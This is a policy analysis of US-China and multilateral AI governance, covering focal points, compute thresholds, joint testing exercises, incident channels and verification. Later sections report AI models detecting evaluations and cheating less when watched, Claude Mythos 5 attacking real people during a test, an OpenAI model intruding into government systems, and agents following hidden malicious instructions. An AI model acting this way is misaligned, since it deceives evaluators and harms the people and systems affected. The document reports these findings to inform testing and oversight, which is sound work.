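Schelling had already tried a small version of this game. Two players who could not communicate each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, the first would get $3 and the second $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Heads was the more obvious answer, and 16 of the 22 people in the first position chose it. So did 15 of the 22 in the second position, even though a match on heads paid them less. Random pairs of these players would match about 58 percent of the time. When Schelling had asked 42 people the same question with nothing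 to divide, 36 had said heads, so random pairs would match about 76 percent of the time. A focal point can therefore still help people coordinate when their interests conflict, but it works less well.

The two explanations are compatible. Garrett himself argued in 1992 that the rules of the internal market suited France and Germany, its most powerful members. Strong states may rule out the agreements they dislike, and states may then settle on a focal point among those that remain. How much power and focal points each matter depends largely on how unequal the payoffs are.

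### The OECD definition of an AI system

Choosing a definition of AI is close to the pure coordination problems Schelling described. A law on AI has to specify what it covers, and many wordings would do. The OECD published a definition with its AI principles in 2019, and its members revised it in November 2023. Several later texts adopted one version or the other.

| Text | Date | OECD wording it follows |
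|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act | 2021 | 2019 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 2023, with small changes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | 2023, almost word for word |

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that the OECD's wording attracted governments that had alternatives. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had its own definition, with an annex listing techniques that included statistical methods. During the negotiations, lawmakers replaced that definition with language close to the OECD's. But the EU also influenced the OECD's wording, because most EU governments are OECD members and helped revise the definition while they were negotiating the Act.

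Agreement was easy partly because a definition settles only what a law covers, leaving each legislature free to decide what duties to attach. Krasner's question about who takes part still applies, since China is outside the OECD. China's 2023 rules on generative AI use a different definition, based on a system's ability to produce text, images and other content.

The 2019 wording also shows how states can lose a focal point when the institution updates it and only some of them adopt the change. After ChatGPT's release, the OECD's members added "content" to the definition's list of possible AI outputs and dropped the requirement that humans define a system's objectives. Congress did not change the American statute. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion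 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order used that statute to define the new term. The new US term therefore relies on the earlier definition, while the EU uses the revised one.

The difference probably matters little in practice, because a court could treat generated text as a "recommendation" or "decision", or as the product of a prediction. But no international court can make the European and American readings agree, as the Court of Justice could for mutual recognition. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in 2025, but they do not bind anyone in the United States.

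### Why lawmakers chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to test it and report serious incidents. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the US government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10²⁶ had become the obvious threshold to copy, and California's legislature used it later that year in its law on frontier AI.

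No research shows that danger begins at either number. Schelling's work helps explain why lawmakers chose them. He asked people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if everybody named the same one. Twelve said a million dollars, and only three gave an amount that was not a power of ten. He also pointed out that a car salesman who calculates a lowest price of $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to take off the $7.63. A threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁵ would invite the same haggling, because nobody could explain why it should not be 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the threshold is a power of ten, the next candidate is ten times larger or smaller, so a government that wants to move it has to ask for a conspicuous change.

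A preference for round numbers does not determine which power of ten to use, and the two sides chose differently. The United States chose 10²⁶ operations and the EU chose 10²⁵. In October 2023, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶, so the American rule applied only to future models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the European threshold covered the best models already on the market. Most of the leading developers were American, which may explain part of the difference. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be above the European threshold and below the American one. Its developer must meet the European duties to sell it in Europe, whatever American law requires. The size of the European market gives the EU some of the power that Krasner described, so the two governments have less need to agree on a number.

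Better algorithms make both thresholds less meaningful, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed just under 10²⁵ by early 2026, below both thresholds.

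The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to cover the strongest models of the future, but several of them now fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He also wrote that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high, so outsiders could not easily have told whether a model was above the threshold.

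Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, but governments would find it harder to converge on one that changes every year. They could instead regulate models by what they can do, which is closer to what lawmakers care about, but they would then have to agree on which abilities matter, how to measure them and what score is too high. None of these questions has an answer as obvious as a power of ten, although the International Network's guidance on testing might eventually provide one. The EU compromises by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below 10²⁵ if it judges the model to be just as capable. The threshold settles most cases and the Commission decides the difficult ones, much as the Court did for mutual recognition. American and Chinese regulators have no shared body that could do this.

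### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed, using different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for "AI incidents". Apart from the name and the order of the two countries, the texts are almost identical, though the White House put the next exchange "by" November and the State Council put it "in" November.

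The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump made a weaker claim, writing in a post that Xi "seemed to like" the name (Al Jazeera, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). When asked about the term the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting it, replying that it respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November, the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting still used "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

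In terms of the games above, the two governments did not need to choose the same name. Each could publish its own text for its own public, and the dialogue could go ahead under two names. Yonhap reported that Trump wanted the new word because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". China had no reason to hold up an agreement over that. Insisting on one name would have created a dispute over who gave way, for little benefit.

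Two names are harmless as long as they refer to the same thing, and for now they appear to, because the American order defines SI as everything the statute calls AI. But "superintelligence" ordinarily has a much narrower meaning, usually an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Giella quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, who expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near that level. The American definition may also change, since the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a later administration read "SI incidents" in the narrow sense, the Chinese version of the channel would cover an accident with an ordinary model, but the American version would not.

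Choosing a single name would not have brought the United States and China any closer on their larger disagreements, including the one over global governance of AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, warning that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

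Diplomats have often used vague wording to reach agreements they could not have reached otherwise. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text left out "the" before "territories", so governments that wanted a complete withdrawal and governments that did not could both vote for it. The resolution passed unanimously, and governments have argued ever since about how much territory it covers.

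The word in the US-China texts most likely to cause this kind of trouble is "incident", which both governments used. Stan notes that the White House document does not specify what counts as one. It could mean a cyberattack by an AI agent, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a dangerous result in a laboratory test that harms nobody. Suppose a Chinese developer found that a model had copied itself to outside computers, and shut it down within an hour. Beijing could decide that this was not an incident and stay silent. If Washington found out later, it would have no agreed standard for deciding whether Beijing had broken its word.

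## How joint testing and scientific reports build shared knowledge of AI

Joint tests and scientific reports deal mainly with states' uncertainty about AI technology, rather than their uncertainty about each other. If Washington learned that a Chinese model had copied itself to outside computers, it might not know how dangerous such a model is or what else Beijing had kept quiet. Both governments would be uncertain about the danger and could learn more by working together, but Beijing might prefer to keep Washington guessing about what else it had kept quiet.

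### How a finding can reveal a common interest

The payoffs in the earlier sections assume that both governments already know untested models are dangerous. To see what difference that knowledge makes, suppose each untested model causes an expected harm of *h* to each state, whichever one released it. Before subtracting harm, a state gets 3 if both test, 4 if both skip testing, 6.5 if it alone skips testing and 1.5 if it alone tests. The table gives A's payoffs after subtracting *h* for each untested model.

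| Expected harm *h* | Both test | Only A skips tests | Only A tests | Both skip tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −4 |

If the models are harmless, both states do best by skipping the tests, so they have no reason to make an agreement. An agreement becomes worthwhile when 4 − 2*h* falls below 3, that is, when *h* is above 0.5. When *h* is 1.5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they have a common interest but are still tempted to cheat. When *h* is above 3.5, each would test its models whatever the other did. Knowledge of the danger can therefore give governments a reason to cooperate, but only a very large danger would lead them to test without an agreement.

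European governments faced a similar problem with acid rain. In the late 1960s, Swedish scientists blamed the acid in Scandinavian lakes on sulphur from other countries. The accused governments had reason to doubt them, since Sweden would benefit if others paid to clean up. Eleven countries, including Britain and West Germany, then measured the pollution together through the OECD, and in 1977 they reported that sulphur did cross borders in significant amounts. Britain and West Germany still resisted cuts. West Germany changed its position in 1982, after alarm about its own forests persuaded it that it was a victim too, but Britain stayed out of the first agreement to cut sulphur in 1985. The joint study had established where the sulphur went, but each government still had to decide whether the damage mattered enough to act.

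A calculation shows why the joint study could persuade where the Swedish one had not. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that new models carry a harm of 1.5 and an 80 percent chance that they carry none. Its expected *h* is 0.3, too low for an agreement. B's scientists then announce that the models are dangerous. A believes they would certainly announce this if it were true, but would also do so 80 percent of the time if the models were safe, because B gains when A slows down. The announcement therefore raises A's estimate from 20 percent to only 24 percent, and *h* to 0.36. If scientists from both countries make the announcement, and A thinks they would do so only 10 percent of the time if the models were safe, its estimate rises to 71 percent. Expected harm is then 1.07, and A wants an agreement.

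A's own scientists can also explain the finding to their ministers. The political scientist Peter Haas called such networks of experts "epistemic communities" in 1992, and argued that they have most influence when officials are unsure what their interests are. But shared knowledge can also make cooperation harder. If a test shows that a model is excellent at breaking into computers, both governments learn how dangerous it is and how useful it would be to have the best such model.

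### The first two joint exercises

The International Network's members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how to measure AI together. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. They used school mathematics problems, a reading test that shows whether a model invents answers that aren't in the text, and general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages. The members knew that at least the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to practise the procedure. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that they found minor differences in method could affect the results. An agreement on testing would therefore have to specify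 the method too.

Members used the second exercise to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore's institute gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Institutes then graded the answers in languages their staff knew.

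On average, graders found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English. Defences against jailbreaks were weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Unexpectedly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

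The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 19 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. In a typical disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Translation also caused problems, because Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two institutes could therefore grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

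### The third exercise: AI agents

In the third exercise, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. They published it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part. The United States did not, but the others used its code for one of the benchmarks.

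*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both halves of the work. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly requested something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read, or contained an innocent request that was easy to mishandle. One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent, far below the conversation scores in the second exercise. But agents also had to complete the harmless tasks to pass, and in English they failed to carry out about 30 percent of those. The low scores therefore reflect both unsafe behavior and a lack of skill, so a more capable agent might score better without being any safer.

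An agent's results in one language did not reliably predict its results in another. The French institute found that one agent passed more often in English than in French (60 percent against 51), while the other passed more often in French (35 percent against 24). The choice of grader could affect results even more. On 25 English tasks with hidden instructions, Japan's graders passed one agent 84 percent of the time, while an AI grader passed it only 28 percent. The samples are small and come from single runs, but the gap is large enough to reverse a verdict on whether the agent was safe.

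Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run 119 practice tasks on two models whose weights anyone can download, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped.

The models were also inconsistent. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, two institutes that try once each will disagree half the time. Ten attempts would almost certainly include a success, which is what matters if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

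Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller test of data leaks with more realistic tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* links this test to problems in the third exercise. Each country's institute built its own test environment from a common design, so they could check how much the results depended on who had built it.

### What the Network asks of evaluators

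By February 2026 the members had agreed on some general principles, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their purpose, let others repeat their work and consider different languages. Members had not agreed on how much to publish or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

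In July, the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, turned some of this into detailed guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they first write down exactly what they want to measure, then inspect the questions to check that they measure it. Evaluators should also avoid benchmarks on which the leading models all score near the top, as happened in the Network's own first exercise, and consider whether the answers were in a model's training data.

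Under the guidance on comparability, evaluators should always score every model in the same way. They may prompt models differently when they want to find each model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because instructions that suit one model can understate another's ability. Evaluators may need to adjust their prompts repeatedly, for instance to reduce refusals, and they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also avoid fitting the prompts so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects the model's general ability.

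The guide also covers logs and debugging, according to the AI Security Institute. A score alone does not show why a model failed, but a second institute with the same logs can tell whether the model was weak or the test was broken. In the third exercise, the institutes checked transcripts for missing files, cut-off outputs and models that stopped before finishing the task.

The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or whether it helps people do harm they could not do otherwise. It also leaves out how to interpret results and the special problems of testing agents. These omissions are reasonable in a first guide for new evaluators, but they include most of what a government would need to estimate *h*. The Network plans to work on agents next.

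### Two scientific reports

Experts also assess existing research for governments through the International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects, outside military uses |
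| Members | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts with three-year terms, no more than two from one country |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text | The chair and the writers | The panel's members |
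| Editions | Second full edition in February 2026 | Yearly, with the first due at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 |

In both cases the experts decide the final wording. Governments, by contrast, approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This makes the summaries harder for them to dispute later, but it also lets any government press for weaker wording. The AI reports can be blunter and faster to write, but governments can ignore them more easily.

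In the Safety Report's second edition, the experts found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. They also warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release.

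The UN panel is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It covers a broader subject than the Safety Report and has a stronger claim to represent the world, with two American and two Chinese members. But the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States also declined to back the second Safety Report, although China nominated an adviser to it. Bengio belongs to both groups, so agreement between their reports would not amount to two independent confirmations.

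### Who is missing and what stays secret

China's part in the two reports does little to make up for its absence from the International Network. The Network has tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute to help design the test, check the translation or object to the result. In the calculation above, Beijing would assign a high probability to a false alarm from ten governments that include the United States and many of its allies. Chinese scientists could repeat the tests on models that anyone can download, but not on an unreleased American model.

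The institutes depend on the companies for that access. The British government says in the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that its institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to improve their safeguards. This gives the institute information that no published benchmark could provide, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result may be less willing to cooperate next time. In September 2026, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* reported that key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, and raised the question of how to make the results useful.

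Even when an institute has access, it may withhold what it finds. Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would hold back details about chemical, biological or nuclear hazards, hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the test questions. Other governments then have to trust the summary. In the third exercise, the members did not name the models. UK AISI's December 2026 study also included a model under the code name DERWENT without disclosing its owner, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Governments can learn something about AI in general from such results, but they cannot check them.

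### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use if it can distinguish between them. The third exercise found signs that agents could do this. One agent invented an identity for a social security application and described the task as a simulation. In the English tasks, graders noticed at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. These cases arose partly because the simulated tools were unrealistic.

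At least one leading model now routinely suspects that it is being tested. In the study behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. 凤凰网科技 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider the possibility of a test and carry on as before, so the 96 percent figure does not show how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about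 whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates recognised nine tests in ten, it would cheat in about 10 percent of tests and in 34 percent of the real tasks that it did not mistake for tests.

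Experts can disagree about why a model looks safe. During a British test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they examined afterwards. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

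When a model suspects that it is being tested, its bad behaviour is much stronger evidence than its good behaviour, so tests can reveal a danger more reliably than they can rule one out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to think nothing is real.

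### Which findings could change a government's decision

A government deciding whether to seek an agreement needs to know whether the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile, and whether it would suffer from other countries' models as well as its own. It does not need an exact value for *h*. The joint exercises have so far done little to answer either question. Scores for fraud in Telugu or Kiswahili help governments protect the people who use these models, but Washington and Beijing can learn almost nothing from them about a shared catastrophe. The Network's guidance would be more useful after governments had decided to cooperate, because they would then have to agree on what counts as a proper test.

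The Safety Report comes closer, since it covers the possibility that AI could help novices make biological weapons, which threatens every country. It probably has more authority with Beijing than the Network does, because China nominated an adviser. But a yearly report cannot keep up with the models. The second edition, for example, appeared before Mythos 5.2 existed.

Failures like the Mythos 5 incident may be the most persuasive evidence, because they show a model doing harm that its testers did not intend. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so the problem is not limited to one company. American and Chinese scientists could repeat such an experiment together on models that both countries have already released for download, without revealing either side's best systems. A joint result would do more to settle whether the two governments face a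 common danger than another exercise among the Network's current members.

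## How states learn about a rival's AI capabilities and conduct

If American and Chinese scientists tested a published model together, they could agree on how dangerous it was. But they still wouldn't know what unreleased models the other country's laboratories had, or whether its government was keeping its promises about testing. Each government knows these things about itself and can only guess about the other. Economists call this private information. Asking for it does little good, because the other side may have a reason to lie.

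James Fearon applied this idea to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that expected the same result from a war could both do better by settling beforehand on similar terms. They may fail to settle because each knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight. A weak state would claim to be strong to get better terms, so a strong state's claim is not convincing. A strong state may also want to hide its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even. Japan might have won concessions by explaining why it rated its chances higher than Russia did, but it attacked instead because explaining would have given away its military plans.

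Governments have incentives to hide or misrepresent their AI capabilities and conduct. One that is behind may exaggerate its progress to seem worth bargaining with, while one that is ahead may hide its best models so that nobody can copy them. Any government gains by saying that it tests all its models, whether or not it does.

### What an institution can add

Suppose A intends to keep the testing agreement but thinks B is only 25 percent likely to do the same, below the one third needed to make signing worthwhile. B can declare that it will test every model, but it would make the same declaration if it intended to cheat, so A's estimate doesn't change. Signing is worth 0.75 to A and staying out is worth 1, so A stays out.

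Now suppose inspectors can check B before A holds back any of its own models, and they detect cheating with probability *d*. If they catch B, A drops the agreement and gets 1. Signing is then worth 0.75 + 0.75*d* to A, which is more than 1 if *d* is above one third. Inspectors who missed half of all violations would therefore be good enough. Their speed would matter too, because a state gains more the longer its cheating goes unnoticed.

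Declarations are more useful when someone can check them. If a government declares 40,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 50,000, the government can't easily blame the discrepancy on a difference of interpretation.

Institutions can also require governments to notify each other of certain events. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention requiring members to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the Soviet Union signed it.

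A trusted third party can inspect what rivals will not show each other and report only its conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, for example, check whether all of a plant's nuclear material is accounted for without publishing how the plant works. This requires both sides to believe that the inspectors are competent and will keep what they see confidential.

### The US-China dialogue, from Beijing to Shenzhen

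The United States and China held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round under President Biden. The current dialogue dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

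The United States and China did not formalise their AI dialogue until 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced it. The United States had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The AI talks therefore gained a forum that already met regularly, though economic officials rather than AI specialists lead it.

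Trump seemed less enthusiastic. On 24 September, a few hours before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this with what Trump's Treasury secretary was negotiating. By 26 September both governments had still announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

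In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this work. The exchange, if it takes place, would teach each side more about testing than about the other's models, because a government can explain how it tests a model for hacking ability without revealing how well its own models hack.

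Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent named an understanding on human control of military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, but *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported nothing from him about the incident channel. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

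### Will anyone answer?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments still had not defined an incident. They also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, and they had not announced a separate date for the exchange due in November. The governments have agreed to create the channel, but there is no public sign that it is operating.

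The companies that build the models have no announced role either, although they will usually be the first to know about an incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether Washington had ordered the intrusion, and American officials might have had to ask OpenAI before they could answer.

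The history of hotlines is another reason for doubt. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect their reports, as Lawfare recounts. In several later crises between the United States and China, the main problem was getting China to respond. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by mistake according to Washington, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that calls went unanswered in 2001, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. China left a defence telephone link dormant in 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese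 balloon crossed the United States. Using that link requires 48 hours' notice, by which time an AI agent could have spread through many networks.

The crises of 1999, 2001 and 2022 all began with US actions. Silence was one way for Beijing to show anger or gain time to decide on a response, and a better phone line would not have changed that. An AI incident may be different if the caller is warning of a danger to the other side, because the other side then has a reason to listen.

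The harder problem may be getting a government to report an incident that its own country's model caused. Suppose that admitting the incident does the government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, while silence does it 4 units if the rival discovers the incident and mistakes it for an attack. If the chance of discovery is *r*, silence does 4*r* units of harm on average, so the government should report when *r* is above one quarter. A channel will therefore work better between governments that are good at detecting intrusions themselves. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation.

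Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities to set up an alert system; they don't have to trust each other first. Named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents could help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with a smaller step, having the two sides discuss incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These discussions would reveal few secrets, but they would let officials practise before an emergency and learn where they disagree about what counts as a serious incident.

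### What governments learn without an institution

Governments already know a lot about each other's AI, partly because companies publish so much. Many leading Chinese developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can compare them with American models. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, China Daily reported.

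That figure is easy to misread because a small difference in scores can mean a larger one in reliability. If the leading model gets 90 percent of questions right, a model 3 percent behind gets 87.3 percent right and makes 27 percent more mistakes. Published scores also cover only the models that companies choose to release, while a government worried about a sudden lead mostly wants to know about unreleased ones.

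National institutes can test a rival's open models without permission. In September 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them weaker than the best American models. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A Chinese institute cannot download most of the leading American models, because they are closed. Open publication therefore gives the United States more information about Chinese models than it gives China about American ones.

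Intelligence services can look for what companies do not publish. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and spies or intercepted messages may reveal what its owners plan to train there. But a government that publishes such evidence may show the rival how the evidence was collected, and if it withholds the evidence, others have to take its word.

The dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model, shows how hard it is to settle an accusation. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September 2026,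 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok reported that China called the accusation "groundless".

Neither government can easily convince the other, or anyone else. The best evidence is probably in American companies' records of who used their models, but those companies compete with the accused firms, and the records contain customers' data. The accused firms know what they trained on but have a strong incentive to deny copying. No international body has the authority to examine both sides' records. A neutral panel could at least separate the factual question of whether the firms copied outputs on a large scale from the question of whether such copying is theft.

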